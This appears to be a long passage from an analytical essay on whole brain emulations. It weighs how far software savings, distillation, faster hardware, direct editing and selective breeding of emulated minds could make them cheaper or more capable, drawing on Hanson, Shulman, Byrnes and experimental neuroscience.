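Better software could also make ems cheaper. Emulation efficiency is the number of ems of a given speed that a fixed amount of hardware can run. Hanson predicted in 2008 that the first em project would easily raise emulation efficiency by several factors of ten. Yudkowsky objected that engineers can't know which details to leave out without understanding what those details do. Hanson replied that the builders of the first emulations would include every detail that might matter, and many of those details would turn out to be unnecessary.

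The savings found so far mostly support Hanson on this point. Skipping idle synapses cuts the arithmetic by a factor of 10 to 50, and it requires knowing only the equation for how a synapse fades, not which synapses store a memory or help with a proof. Lowering the precision also requires no knowledge of the mind, only checks that rounding errors stay small.

But these savings may come too early to help the project that Hanson describes. According to the Future of Humanity Institute roadmap, programs that jump from spike to spike are about as fast as programs that advance step by step, while djbinder finds a large difference. They use different step-by-step programs as the baseline. Djbinder's recalculates every synapse at every step, while the roadmap's updates every neuron at every step but processes a synapse only when a spike reaches it. With 10,000 synapses per neuron and one spike a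 second, the roadmap's program handles 10,000 updates and 10,000 spike deliveries per neuron each second, and a program that jumps between spikes has about as many deliveries to handle. Existing simulators already process synapses only when spikes arrive. A competent team would build this saving into its first em, so it could not gain the same speedup again a month later.

The remaining savings are harder to judge. The roadmap cites a simplified neuron model that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich published in 2003. It needs 13 operations per millisecond, compared with 1,200 for the standard biophysical equations, and reproduces about as many of the firing patterns seen in real neurons. But its variables don't correspond to anything physical in the cell, so scan data about membrane proteins would be hard to feed into it. Since memory sets the number of chips, simpler neurons would do little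 to lower an em's cost. They could make the em faster, because updating the neurons takes 11 of the 20 microseconds.

Longer steps would also help with speed, since a one-millisecond step would give the computer ten times as long to finish each one. But they could disrupt learning, because whether a synapse strengthens or weakens can depend on which of two neurons fired first, with a precision finer than 5 milliseconds. Sandberg and Bostrom thought it prudent to assume an upper limit on step length somewhere between 0.4 and 1.4 milliseconds.

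Deleting weak synapses is the one change here that clearly reduces memory, and djbinder estimates the possible gain at 2 to 10 times. Engineers might be able to find the limits of simplification by testing, without a theory. The roadmap suggests keeping a "gold standard" model at the highest available resolution and checking how much a version that is cheaper to run can differ from it before anyone notices. With a working em, that would mean running a trimmed copy beside the original and giving both the same work and conversation.

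This answers Yudkowsky's objection for faults that show up quickly. If a trimmed copy can no longer follow a conversation, the engineers know within minutes. A copy that slowly becomes depressed, or learns a little worse each month, is much harder to catch. At five times human speed, a trial lasting one subjective year takes 73 calendar days, so a team could run only five in a row in Hanson's year. It could run many at once, but each would need tens of thousands of chips, and each failed copy might be a suffering person. One factor of ten in the first year seems plausible, but several would need something more radical than trimming.

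### Distillation

The more radical option is distillation, which means training a smaller neural network to imitate the em or separate regions of its brain. If a distilled em needed only Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ operations per second, about 15 H100s could do the arithmetic for $30 an hour. That is over a thousand times cheaper than djbinder's central estimate and well below a senior professional's pay. The $30 figure holds only if the contents of 170 trillion synapses would fit into 15 chips, which nobody has shown.

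How well distillation works may depend on whether the brain divides neatly into regions. If it does, engineers could record every spike entering and leaving a region of the em and train a replacement on that record. Work on mice offers some support for this approach. A network trained on 900 minutes of recordings from 67,000 neurons in the visual cortex could predict how individual neurons would respond to new videos. If the brain doesn't divide neatly, engineers could train only on the em's outward behaviour, which carries far less information.

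Djbinder guesses that distilling an em's next few seconds of behaviour might be fairly cheap compared with making the em, but is much less confident about distilling how its beliefs and memories develop over months and years. Training the network to do that might require data from months or years of the em's life. At $40,000 an hour and five times human speed, one subjective year costs about $70 million. Ten years, run one after another, would cost $700 million and take two calendar years, and the em might object to living through them.

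A distilled em might not be an emulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, and it could fail in the same way as the language model trained on a diary. This may not matter for answering routine questions, but it matters a great deal for a researcher who has to keep learning. The update rules are the hardest thing to distil because their effects take longest to appear.

Some scientists hope to train models of a brain without building an em first. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports on a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that researchers would collect over five years, and notes doubts that the plan is feasible or useful. Even if it succeeds, its recordings from living people can't include the spikes of most single neurons, and distilling an em region by region would require those spikes.

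### The speed explosion

Ems run on computers, so ems who design faster computers could themselves think faster. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff made an argument of this kind in 1985, and the philosopher David Chalmers, who restated it in 2010, called the result a speed explosion. Suppose each doubling of computer speed takes the designers two years of work. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, never exceeds four years, so on these assumptions speed would grow without limit within that time.

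The argument applies to ems more directly than to most machines, because faster hardware lets an em do more thinking per day without anyone having to make it cleverer. But for twenty years, chips have improved mainly by doing more things at once, while the speed at which they do one thing after another has barely risen. Denser chips with more memory let each em run on fewer chips, so the same money buys more copies. An em's speed depends on how quickly chips finish a step and exchange spikes, which improves much more slowly. Doubling the number of designers helps less than doubling their speed, because some parts of a design have to wait for others.

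Manufacturing also takes calendar time, however fast the designers think. Suppose that each new generation of chips doubles an em's speed and needs two subjective years of design and six calendar months to make, test and install. The first doubling then takes two and a half years. Ten doublings, enough for a thousandfold speed-up, take nine years instead of four. After that, design time is negligible but each doubling still takes six months, so growth is very fast but steadily exponential rather than explosive. Amdahl's law applies again, since faster minds cannot shorten manufacturing. Six months is also optimistic if a new generation needs a new factory, which takes years to build.

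These waits would seem very long to a fast em. Making a batch of advanced chips takes about three months, which is 15 subjective months at five times human speed and 250 subjective years at a thousand times. Experiments on living tissue cause similar delays, since neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature before they can be used to study update rules. Meanwhile, ems could run simulations or improve the software they run on. Improving software doesn't require a factory or living tissue, so gains in emulation efficiency might compound sooner than gains in hardware, if enough efficiency gains remain to be found.

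## Could an em rewrite its own brain to think better?

None of the savings described so far would let an em follow a proof that the original person could never have followed. That would require changing the emulated brain itself, for instance by strengthening certain connections, altering how one type of neuron responds, or adjusting the update rules so that the brain learns faster. The em could make these changes itself, working on a copy. Changing the numbers in the file would be trivial, but knowing which ones to change might be very hard.

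### Tangled code

Hanson (2016), in *Critical take on The Age of Em*, a mailing-list exchange, compares the brain to old, tangled object code. Programmers write software as source code, with named parts and explanatory comments, and a compiler turns it into object code, a long string of machine instructions that runs well but is very hard to read. Given dozens of decades-old financial programs in this form, a programmer could copy and run them all, but would struggle to extract a general design for financial software. The brain may be even harder to understand, because nobody ever wrote source code for it.

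Rafal Smigrodzki, arguing with Hanson, thought the comparison misleading. He said that brains are modular and organise themselves, so a few principles, acting on experience, produce most of the detail, and an editor would need to learn only those principles. He pointed to brain-machine interfaces, in which a few hundred electrodes and some software move a limb while bypassing the cerebellum and the spinal cord. Hanson replied that one such case doesn't show that brains are more modular than ordinary programs, and that nobody knows how many other details the principles need to work. The idea that brains would be vastly easier to understand than software sounded to him like wishful thinking.

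The two men's underlying disagreement was about how many separate mechanisms a brain contains. Hanson thinks there are a great many. That is also his main reason for thinking a sudden takeoff very unlikely, according to notes on a conversation with him by Open Philanthropy (2016), now called Coefficient Giving. If a few dozen principles accounted for most of the brain's abilities, an editor who understood them might improve the whole brain at once. With thousands of special-purpose mechanisms, each improvement would help with only one kind of task.

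Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, has a different reason for doubt. He calls a method of creating intelligence "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Machine learning probably qualifies, since a better learning algorithm should produce a more capable system. Biological reproduction does not, at least without genetic engineering, because improving the act of conception does not make the children more intelligent. Emulation is like reproduction in this respect. Making an emulation of a physicist more accurate only makes it more like that physicist, and an exact emulation cannot be made more accurate. Chalmers concludes that emulation on its own is "not clearly a path" to intelligence above the human level.

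His verdict is about copying brains more accurately. He allows that people might also modify emulated brains significantly, or learn enough from them to build something better by another method.

### A thousand tweaks

Hanson expects some editing. In his forecast of em wages, he assumes that about a thousand useful tweaks will exist by the time competition has pushed pay down close to the cost of hardware. In *Variations*, a later chapter of *The Age of Em*, he predicts an initial burst of exploration, after which the range of feasible tweaks grows slowly and "perhaps does not add much value". He thinks the brain's design is so complex that ems are unlikely to lose any major human capacity. Tweaks would more probably weaken inclinations, such as those towards art, sex or parenting. An em altered in this way might get more work done without being able to think anything the original couldn't.

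A Reddit user asked Hanson whether ems could ever become smarter than humans. He answered that they would eventually find ways to, but that he wasn't sure it would make much difference (reprinted in *A Few Places Will Let Ems Go Wild*).

The combined effect of a thousand tweaks depends heavily on their size. If each raised an em's output by 0.1% and the effects multiplied, its output would be 1.001¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2.7, times the original. At 1% each, it would be about 21,000 times the original. So Hanson's conclusion requires most tweaks to be tiny, or to overlap so that each adds less when combined with the others.

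### What an editor could do to an em

An em's editor could pause the em, save it, change any synapse, run the result, and go back to the saved version if the change did harm, whereas a neurosurgeon has one patient and usually one attempt. The editor could also record every spike of every neuron, which nobody can do in a living mammal.

The editor would also have far better experimental controls than biologists do. Two copies that start from the same saved state and receive the same inputs, including the same random numbers, will behave identically. If the editor changes one synapse in one copy, every later difference between the two comes from that change. Biologists can't run such a comparison, because no two animals are alike and even one animal differs from day to day.

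Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggests starting with changes that people already know how to make. Programmers could alter a copy of an em to mimic the effects of drugs, neurosurgery or genetic differences. Shulman expects most of these experiments to leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, but thinks a few might make it more productive. The experimenters would delete the failed copies to free the hardware, so the plan needs ems who accept deletion.

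In 1999 Yudkowsky sketched a more targeted approach. He expected the workings of a single brain region to be as hard to understand as a painting examined pixel by pixel, so he proposed starting with the signals between regions, which might have a simpler format. He also wanted to reprogram the visual cortex, which neuroscientists understand relatively well, to model neurons instead of scenes. To raise general intelligence, he would have looked for regions that work by searching through possibilities and given them more power. He would have worked on a duplicate and kept backups.

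Even with full access to its own brain, an em would need some idea of which changes to try. It has about 170 trillion synapses, and testing them one at a time, at one second each, would take more than 5 million years of em time. Worthwhile changes probably involve many synapses at once, which makes the number of possibilities far larger. Running an em on today's chips would also cost $40,000 an hour by the central estimate, so a thousand one-hour trials would cost $40 million. Shulman's suggestion is a sensible way to narrow the search because at least some of the existing methods have been tested in people.

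### Drugs and electrodes

Those trials have found small gains. In 2020 Carl Roberts and colleagues pooled 47 placebo-controlled studies of stimulants in healthy adults who were not short of sleep. Modafinil, which doctors prescribe for narcolepsy, raised test scores by an average of 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Methylphenidate (Ritalin) raised scores by 0.21 overall and by 0.43 on tests of recall. Dextroamphetamine had no significant effect.

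Some published figures are much higher. *Pills or Push-Ups?* (2015) cites an earlier meta-analysis in which methylphenidate improved memory by 1.4 standard deviations. But that analysis found no significant improvement in attention or executive function, as *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* (2018) points out.

Easy tests may miss some of modafinil's benefit. In *Effects of modafinil on non-verbal cognition, task enjoyment and creative thinking* (2013), a placebo-controlled trial with 64 healthy volunteers, the clearest gains came at the hardest stages of tests of memory and planning. But Repantis, Bovy and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants*, gave modafinil to healthy men and found no significant effect on any of their tests.

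Research involves harder thinking than most of these tests. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, gave 40 volunteers the knapsack problem, which involves choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Each volunteer took modafinil, methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine and a placebo in separate sessions. On the drugs, people spent longer and tried more moves, but packed less value. People who did better than average on the placebo tended to do worse than average on the drugs. Chance alone would pull high scores back towards the average, but not past it. Bowman and colleagues attribute the reversal to people searching more randomly for a solution.

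These results are discouraging for ems. According to *Pills or Push-Ups?*, people who start with low scores gain the most from modafinil. *Focus on Cognitive Enhancement* (2025), an overview of such drugs, finds the benefits mainly where the brain has suffered damage or degeneration. The people others would want to copy by the million are exceptional, so they would probably gain the least. *Stimulant abuse as a coping strategy* (2022) also suggests that stimulants may improve memory only by making people more alert. An em's owner can keep it alert more easily by saving it when it is well rested and starting each task from that copy. Shulman thinks this alone might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour.

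Evolution may explain why the gains are so small. If a simple chemical change could have made our ancestors much cleverer without drawbacks, it would probably have evolved already. This argument is weaker for ems, because a change that burned too many calories for a forager, or damaged the heart, might be harmless in software.

Electrical stimulation has a similar record. In 2015 Jared Horvath and colleagues pooled results from studies in which healthy people received a single session of weak direct current through the scalp. None of their 59 analyses showed a significant effect on thinking. Alternating current timed to the brain's own rhythms has done better. In 2019 Robert Reinhart and John Nguyen stimulated 42 people aged 60 to 76 for 25 minutes. Their working memory improved to about the level of people in their twenties. This large improvement lasted at least 50 minutes, but it restored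 ability that had declined with age.

In 2018, Robert Hampson and colleagues published the closest experiment yet to editing an em. Their subjects were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a region needed for forming memories. The team recorded how each patient's neurons fired when the patient remembered something correctly, built a model of the pattern, and then stimulated the hippocampus with that pattern during new trials. Memory scores rose by about 35%. The study had only eight patients, however, and this too may have been repair, because epilepsy often damages memory. Even so, the effect was much larger than that of any drug in Roberts's analysis, and the method was much more precise.

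The drug trials don't set an upper limit on what editing could do, because a pill acts on every receptor of a given kind, including those in regions where the change does harm. Editing could confine the same change to a few thousand cells, but someone would first have to find out which ones.

### Living with half a brain

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a child's brain to stop severe epilepsy. In 2022 Michael Granovetter and colleagues tested how well 40 people who had had the operation in childhood could recognise words and faces. The patients averaged 86% correct, compared with 96% for 58 people with intact brains. Margaret Pulsifer and colleagues reported in 2004 on 71 such patients. Of the 53 with IQ scores from before and after surgery, 34 had scores that changed by less than 15 points.

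If a brain can lose half its tissue and still read, it can probably tolerate many small changes, which would make experiments on ems less dangerous. That tolerance doesn't mean a brain would be easy to improve. An airliner can stay in the air on one of its two engines because its designers gave it spare power, but a mechanic who altered its parts without understanding them would be unlikely to make it faster. If damaging one part of a system does little harm, improving that part may not help much either.

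The patients also had advantages that an edited em might lack. In many of them, the diseased half of the brain had worked badly for years, so the healthy half had probably taken over some of its functions before the operation. They recovered the rest through years of relearning, with young brains and normal update rules. Hanson expects the first ems to come from people at the peak of their careers, and adults who lose the left side of the brain usually recover much less language than children do.

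A comment in *Superintelligence 22*, part of the reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, argues that evolution made minds robust against things that happened to our ancestors, such as ageing and internal bleeding. An em editing its own brain could make changes that no brain has ever undergone, in parts of the mind that have no protection against them.

### Small changes to the update rules

According to a 2026 argument, the brain's fast equations seem to tolerate much more disturbance than its update rules. People who lose large amounts of brain tissue can still think and speak, but small chemical changes can affect what a person learns and feels over weeks or months. For example, common antidepressants alter how people process emotion, benzodiazepines such as Valium impair the formation of new memories, and lack of sleep interferes with storing memories, partly by disrupting protein production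 in cells.

If so, an em with slightly wrong update rules would probably still make sense when it talked, but over time it would drift away from the original person, much as someone might after years on a drug. Making an em much cleverer would be a larger intervention than any of these, so it would probably disturb personality more. It might also cause value drift, a change in what the em cares about.

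The examples vary in quality. One is COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine. A difference of one amino acid in COMT supposedly affects a person's cognitive style, but later meta-analysis found little or no effect on cognitive tests. And most people who take antidepressants remain recognisably themselves.

The argument from small changes to large ones is also weaker than it looks, because the danger seems to depend more on what an edit changes than on how much. Earning a medical degree alters an enormous number of synapses and makes a person far more capable, usually without turning them into someone else. An edit that adds to what an em knows may be fairly safe, while one that alters how it learns will affect everything it learns afterwards.

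Work on mice suggests that an edit to the update rules can improve learning but also cause harm. In 1999 Joe Tsien's group gave mice extra copies of a gene for part of a receptor that helps synapses strengthen. The mice learned faster and remembered longer than ordinary mice on several tests. Two years later, researchers found that mice with the same change also responded more strongly to persistent pain. They found this side effect only because they tested for it, and an em's editor would also have to know what to test for.

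### What wiring diagrams have taught

Hanson's comparison with object code would be much weaker if researchers could work out what a circuit does from a map of its connections. They have had such a map for the worm *C. elegans* since 1986. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and watched which others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The responses differed from the predictions of models based on the wiring, partly because some neurons also signal through molecules that bypass the synapses.

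An even smaller circuit, of about thirty neurons, controls the rhythmic movements of a lobster's stomach. Its wiring is well known, but after decades of study researchers still can't fully explain how it works, according to a passage from the book *The Idea of the Brain* quoted in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (Byrnes 2023). In 2004 Astrid Prinz and colleagues simulated more than 20 million versions of a simplified three-cell model of part of the circuit. Versions with very different synapses and cell properties produced almost identical rhythms. Editing a circuit like this is hard because the right strength for one synapse depends on all the others.

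Research on the fruit fly has been more successful. Neuroscientists had argued for half a century about two models of how neurons detect motion, and a 2017 map of the fly's motion circuit did not settle the debate. In 2024 Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a network from the wiring of the fly's visual system and trained it to detect motion, letting the training set the unknown properties of the neurons. The activity of the simulated neurons agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. As *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* points out, this result came partly from training. The team could train the network because they already knew what the circuit was for. Nobody can yet specify what a mathematician's neurons are doing during a proof well enough to train a network on it.

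Researchers recorded neurons in a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex while the mouse watched videos, then mapped the wiring. In 2025 Zhuokun Ding and colleagues reported that neurons that respond to similar features are more likely to connect with each other, even across different visual areas. Anyone editing an em's brain would need many general rules like this about how the cortex is organised, but this one doesn't show how to make the mouse see better.

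### Would the first em come with a manual?

Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, distinguishes two kinds of upload. One is a vast list of neurons, each with its measured properties and connections. Its owners could run it, but changing random parts would mostly just break it. The other looks like an unusually complicated machine-learning program. Its learning algorithms are readable, its variables have names such as "prediction error", and only the person's memories, beliefs and desires remain as illegible tables of numbers. Its owners could start experimenting at once, for example by replacing its innate drives.

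Hanson's view that ems will be possible but hard to improve assumes the first kind. Byrnes doubts that anyone can make it. One of his examples is a group of neurons that release the hormone oxytocin in synchronised bursts every few minutes while a mother is nursing. Their behaviour is easy to describe, but no synapses or electrical junctions link them, and researchers needed another twenty years after the first convincing experiments to build a model that reproduced the bursts. Those researchers knew what behaviour they were looking for, whereas a team assembling a brain from measurements of single cells often wouldn't, so it couldn't tell whether its model of a given circuit was right.

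If Byrnes is right, nobody will have a working em until they understand the brain's main algorithms, and by then they will know enough to edit it. The evidence so far is mixed. Shiu's fly model produced the correct feeding activity even though its neurons were identical and it had no training, which supports Hanson. Evidence from the worm and the lobster's stomach supports Byrnes. It also seems possible that builders will understand enough to check each region's behaviour but not enough to improve it.

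Byrnes also gives a rough limit on how much there is to understand. Humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which have to specify the rest of the body too, so he thinks the brain has at most a few thousand distinct functional parts. If it has 2,000 and each takes 100 person-years to work out, the total is 200,000 person-years. That is far too much for one em working alone, as Brown said in 1999, but 5,000 ems running at five times human speed could do it in eight calendar years if experiments on living tissue didn't hold them up.

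By that time ems might have to compete with brain-like AI. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, Byrnes argues, as Bostrom did, that research on emulation would lead to brain-like AI first. He also expects only a modest gain from editing a well-understood upload. In a comment on his 2023 post, he mentions adjusting its motivations, dropping the sense of smell to save computing, and making various changes to its architecture. He thinks all of these together would plausibly yield less than a tenfold improvement for the same amount of computing. He thinks a brain-like AI could still go far beyond human ability, but only by using far more computing power.

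## How much could be gained by breeding from the best copies?

An em's owners could also try to improve it without understanding its brain. They could alter or train many copies in different ways, test them all, and make the next batch from the one that did best. Farmers bred better wheat and cattle in much this way for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes.

### Four kinds of selection

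The simplest kind of selection is choosing whom to scan, since people already differ a great deal in ability. The best of 1,000 people drawn at random from a bell curve would on average score 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million 4.86, so testing a thousand times as many people adds only half as much again. Once the best people have been scanned, further gains from this method have to wait for new people to grow up. A LessWrong commenter suggested using the decades before uploading arrives to select embryos for intelligence, so that the first ems would be abler. The effect would probably be small. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that choosing the best of ten embryos, with the genetic predictors of the time, would add about 2.5 IQ points.

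Restarting an em from its most productive saved state also gives a one-off gain, which Shulman compares to a flat multiplier on output. For a job that needs preparation, the em studies the material first, and the owner then takes a new snapshot and gives each copy part of the work. But all the saved states are of the same person, so once the owner has found a highly productive one, searching through more will yield only slightly better ones.

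Shulman imagines teaching thousands or millions of copies by different methods and using the most successful copy as the template for the next round. Because the copies start out identical, this would compare teaching methods far more reliably than any school can. Human schooling gives only a rough idea of the possible gains. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob pooled data on more than 600,000 people and found that each extra year of education raised IQ by one to five points. But the exceptional adults employers would want to copy have already had most of that benefit.

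The gains from altering copies at random and keeping the best can also accumulate, and this is the only one of the four methods that might produce a mind able to think what the original never could. It also avoids the aging that comes with training. A trained copy is older by the length of its training, and Hanson expects minds to become inflexible after a few centuries. When an alteration works, the owners can apply it to a fresh copy of the original em, which has not aged.

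### Where the variation would come from

Selection works only on differences that pass from one generation to the next, and identical copies have none. In the early 1900s the Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen studied lines of beans that had self-fertilised for so long that each was genetically uniform. Some beans in a line were still heavier than others because of where they had grown. But when Johannsen planted the heaviest and lightest beans from the same line, their offspring weighed the same on average. Likewise, one copy of an uploaded mind may outscore another because it had a better morning. Its descendants would inherit the memory of that morning, but they would be no more talented than the other copy's.

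So the owners would have to create the variation. It makes more sense to vary a few hundred settings that each affect many cells, such as how readily one type of neuron fires. Genetic differences between people work roughly like this, since a gene can change a protein in every cell that makes it. Changing individual synapses at random would be less effective, because a single choice among 1,000 variants supplies only about ten bits of information (2¹⁰ is 1,024), a small fraction of what's needed to find the best strengths for 170 trillion synapses.

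The owners would also have to decide how large the changes should be. In 1930 the geneticist Ronald Fisher argued that a tiny random change to a complex organism has a nearly even chance of helping, while a large one almost always does harm. Small changes are therefore safer, but they leave the variants so alike that even the best is hardly better than the original.

### The arithmetic of selection

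Suppose the owners make 1,000 variants and test each one. If the scores follow a bell curve, the top score will on average be 3.24 standard deviations above the variants' mean. Some of that lead is luck, because no test measures ability perfectly. If the correlation between the test and real ability is 0.5, only half of the lead is real, or 1.62 standard deviations. The variants' mean is also lower than the original em's ability, because most random changes do harm. If the average edit costs one standard deviation, the winner's true gain over the original is

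0.5 × 3.24 − 1 = 0.62 standard deviations.

The result depends heavily on the quality of the test. With a correlation below about 0.31, the winner would on average be worse than the em it came from. The owners could guard against this by retesting the leading variants alongside an unaltered copy and keeping the original if no variant beat it.

The standard deviation in this calculation is the spread between variants of one em, which could be far smaller than the spread between people, whose IQs have a standard deviation of 15 points. If the variants had a standard deviation of 1 point, each generation would gain about 0.6 of a point, and raising the em by 15 points would take 24 generations. If it were 5 points, the same gain would take about five generations. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, because there are no ems yet to alter and test.

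The bell curve probably overestimates the gain. If most edits do little and some do great harm, the damaged minds widen the spread even though few variants are better than the original. Mutations often follow this pattern. When Rafael Sanjuán and colleagues introduced single random mutations into a virus in 2004, about 40% were lethal and only about 4% were beneficial. Brains may tolerate changes better than a virus, whose genome has very little spare capacity, but 1,000 variants could easily include none worth copying.

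### What one generation would cost

Testing one variant for a subjective week (168 hours) takes 33.6 calendar hours at five times human speed. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* gives a central price of $40,000 per calendar hour. At that price, testing one variant costs $1.34 million, and testing 1,000 costs about $1.3 billion.

| Variants | Average top score | True gain | Cost of one generation |
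|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | −0.23 | $13 million |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.25 | $130 million |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.62 | $1.3 billion |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.93 | $13 billion |
| 1 million | 4.86 | 1.43 | $1.3 trillion |

Scores and gains are in standard deviations between variants, under the same assumptions as before. Once a generation has about a thousand variants, extra money is better spent on another generation than on enlarging that one. Ten generations of 1,000 cost as much as one generation of 10,000 and gain more than six times as much, provided that each generation still yields improvements as large as the last.

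Hardware is a tighter limit than money. Running 1,000 variants at once, at 20,000 H100-equivalents each, would take 20 million. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chipmakers had sold about that many by the end of 2025, and perhaps 16 million were in operation. The stock has grown since. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the 60 or so largest sites account for 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the world's deployed AI computing power. That implies a total of about 44 million, though some of those sites are still under construction. One generation would then occupy almost half of the world's AI computing power for a day and a half. That share would fall quickly if growth continued, since Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity grew 2.6 times in the latest year.

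The comparison is rough because an em's chip count depends on memory, while Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts H100-equivalents by how many 8-bit operations a chip can do. This makes little difference for some chips, such as Google's TPUv7, which counts as about 2.3 H100s and has 2.4 times as much memory as one H100.

The owners could test the variants in batches. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, enough to run 85 ems at a time, so it could have tested 1,000 variants in 12 batches over about 17 days. A purchase on that scale might raise the $2 hourly price per chip, though. The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in 2026, and Epoch AI thinks the most likely cause was buying by two companies.

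If ems become 1,000 times cheaper, each will need 20 H100-equivalents and cost $40 an hour. One generation of 1,000 variants would then use 20,000 chips and cost about $1.3 million, which hundreds of organisations could afford, but it would still take 34 hours. The original $1.3 billion would pay for 1,000 generations, which would take almost four years to run one after another. Cheaper hardware allows more and larger breeding programmes, but a single line of descent gets faster only if ems think faster or their owners accept shorter tests.

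Distillation might bring such a price fall early, if it worked. Otherwise, AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, and at that rate a thousandfold improvement would take 26 years. That would be in the early 2050s, soon after Schons's optimistic date for the first human em. The period when a generation costs a billion dollars may therefore end before any em exists.

### Superintelligence in a weekend?

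A LessWrong contributor proposed evolutionary search as a route to an intelligence explosion, and expected the improved ems to eventually understand themselves well enough to take over the process and make deliberate changes. The contributor also described a more modest plan, in which the process stops once the ems are slightly cleverer than humans, and they work on safe AI instead.

One reply went much further, claiming that "you could probably cook up tailor-made superintelligences in a weekend". At five times human speed, a weekend allows one generation with week-long tests. At Hanson's typical speed of 1,000 times human, a subjective week takes ten minutes, so a weekend allows about 285 generations. The timeline is therefore far too short for the first ems, but not absurd for a mature em economy. To support the claim, the commenter said that natural selection had significantly raised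 human intelligence in as few as tens of generations. The contributor asked for a source, noting that the rise in IQ scores over recent decades probably had nothing to do with natural selection.

Another reply was that anyone who could improve ems by evolutionary search would probably understand intelligence well enough to build an AI from scratch. This seems to overlook the method's appeal, which is that it can work without such understanding, just as breeders improved cattle for millennia without being able to build a cow. The objection applies better to the tests, since writing a good test of general intelligence does require some idea of what intelligence is.

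The commenter who imagined superintelligences in a weekend also questioned Hanson's view that owners will know enough to emulate a brain but not enough to change it usefully. He or she asked why owners wouldn't copy genetic variants already associated with intelligence. That would make the search informed rather than random and lower the average harm per edit. In the calculation above, reducing the harm from one standard deviation to half of one would raise the gain from 0.62 to 1.12 with the same hardware.

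### How fast selection has worked in practice

Selection can keep working for a very long time in a population that starts with plenty of variation. In 1896, researchers at the University of Illinois began breeding maize for higher oil content in its kernels. The oil content rose from just under 5% to about 20% after a hundred generations. Meat chickens have changed even faster. In 2014, Martin Zuidhof and colleagues raised chickens from a 1957 strain and a 2005 strain on the same feed. At eight weeks, the older strain averaged 0.9 kilograms and the newer one 4.2.

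The chickens' gain was about 3.2% a year, and a generation of breeding birds takes roughly a year. If an em's ability grew by 3.2% a generation and each generation took 34 hours, a year of breeding would multiply it several thousand times, but that figure is unreliable because traits often stop responding to selection. Starting in 1993, Theodore Garland's group bred mice for how far they ran on a wheel. After about twenty generations, the selected mice ran nearly three times as far as ordinary mice, and then they stopped improving even though the group kept selecting. An em programme with week-long tests would reach its twentieth generation in 28 days. If its gains were as large as the mice's and stopped as soon, the ems' ability would nearly triple in those 28 days and then stop improving.

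These animals and plants began with a large stock of inherited differences, which sexual reproduction kept reshuffling, whereas a line of ems from one person would begin with none. A better comparison may be the experiment that Richard Lenski began in 1988 with twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli*, all descended from a single cell, so every useful difference had to arise by new mutation. The bacteria's fitness, measured by competition against their ancestor, rose by about 37% in the first 2,000 generations and by a total of about 70% by generation 50,000. Improvement slowed greatly but never quite stopped.

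Evolutionary algorithms, which search by mutation and selection, can work on neural networks with millions of connections. In 2017 Felipe Petroski Such and colleagues at Uber used one to train networks to play Atari games. Each generation had 1,000 networks, made by adding random noise to copies of the 20 best from the previous generation. On several games the networks matched or beat those trained by standard methods. Each search used a billion frames of play, which would take about 190 days at normal speed. But those networks started out random and played terribly, so improvements were easy to find. An em of a gifted physicist starts from a brain that evolution and decades of study have already tuned, and most random changes would make it worse.

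Selection also tends to improve the score in whatever way is easiest. In the 1920s and 1930s the psychologist Robert Tryon bred a "bright" line of rats that made few mistakes in a maze and a "dull" line that made many. Within about seven generations the two lines' scores barely overlapped. In 1949 Lloyd Searle gave both lines a wide range of tests and found no sign that the bright rats were better at learning in general. They were keener on food, and the dull rats were more afraid of the maze's mechanical parts. Selecting ems on a week of tests might similarly produce ems who enjoy tests more but are no more capable in general.

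This record suggests that a few dozen generations could produce a real gain, and quickly if the tests are short. It gives little reason to think the gains would continue at the same rate for long, and it includes nothing directly comparable to human reasoning.

### Shulman's superorganisms

Shulman's 2010 paper is mainly about what kind of ems would carry out such experiments. An ordinary em might refuse to be deleted to free hardware for the next round, so Shulman expects "superorganisms" to have an advantage. These are groups of related ems whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

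A superorganism could also profit from its discoveries more easily. If an improved em could copy itself freely, its copies would drive wages down until they earned barely enough to pay for their hardware, so nobody would recover the cost of the research. Patents might help, but Shulman thinks piracy would be far more tempting than with today's software. The members of a superorganism could agree not to make too many copies. And if a training method or edit works only on the em it was developed on, competitors can't use it, so the superorganism's lead can grow.

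Hanson disagrees in *Shulman On Superorgs*. If one copy of an em becomes an excellent lawyer and another an excellent engineer, there may be no easy way to merge them into one mind with both sets of skills. An owner who makes every copy from a single template therefore has to choose, and the template that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. For this reason, Hanson expects a group that keeps returning to one central em to innovate much less than a population whose members adapt separately.

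An edit to a few hundred settings is easier to merge than what a copy learns in a year of legal practice. The edit is a short list of numbers, and because copies of one em match synapse for synapse, the owners can easily apply two such lists to the same brain and test the result, though the edits may interfere with each other. What the copy learns from legal practice is spread over an unknown number of synapses.

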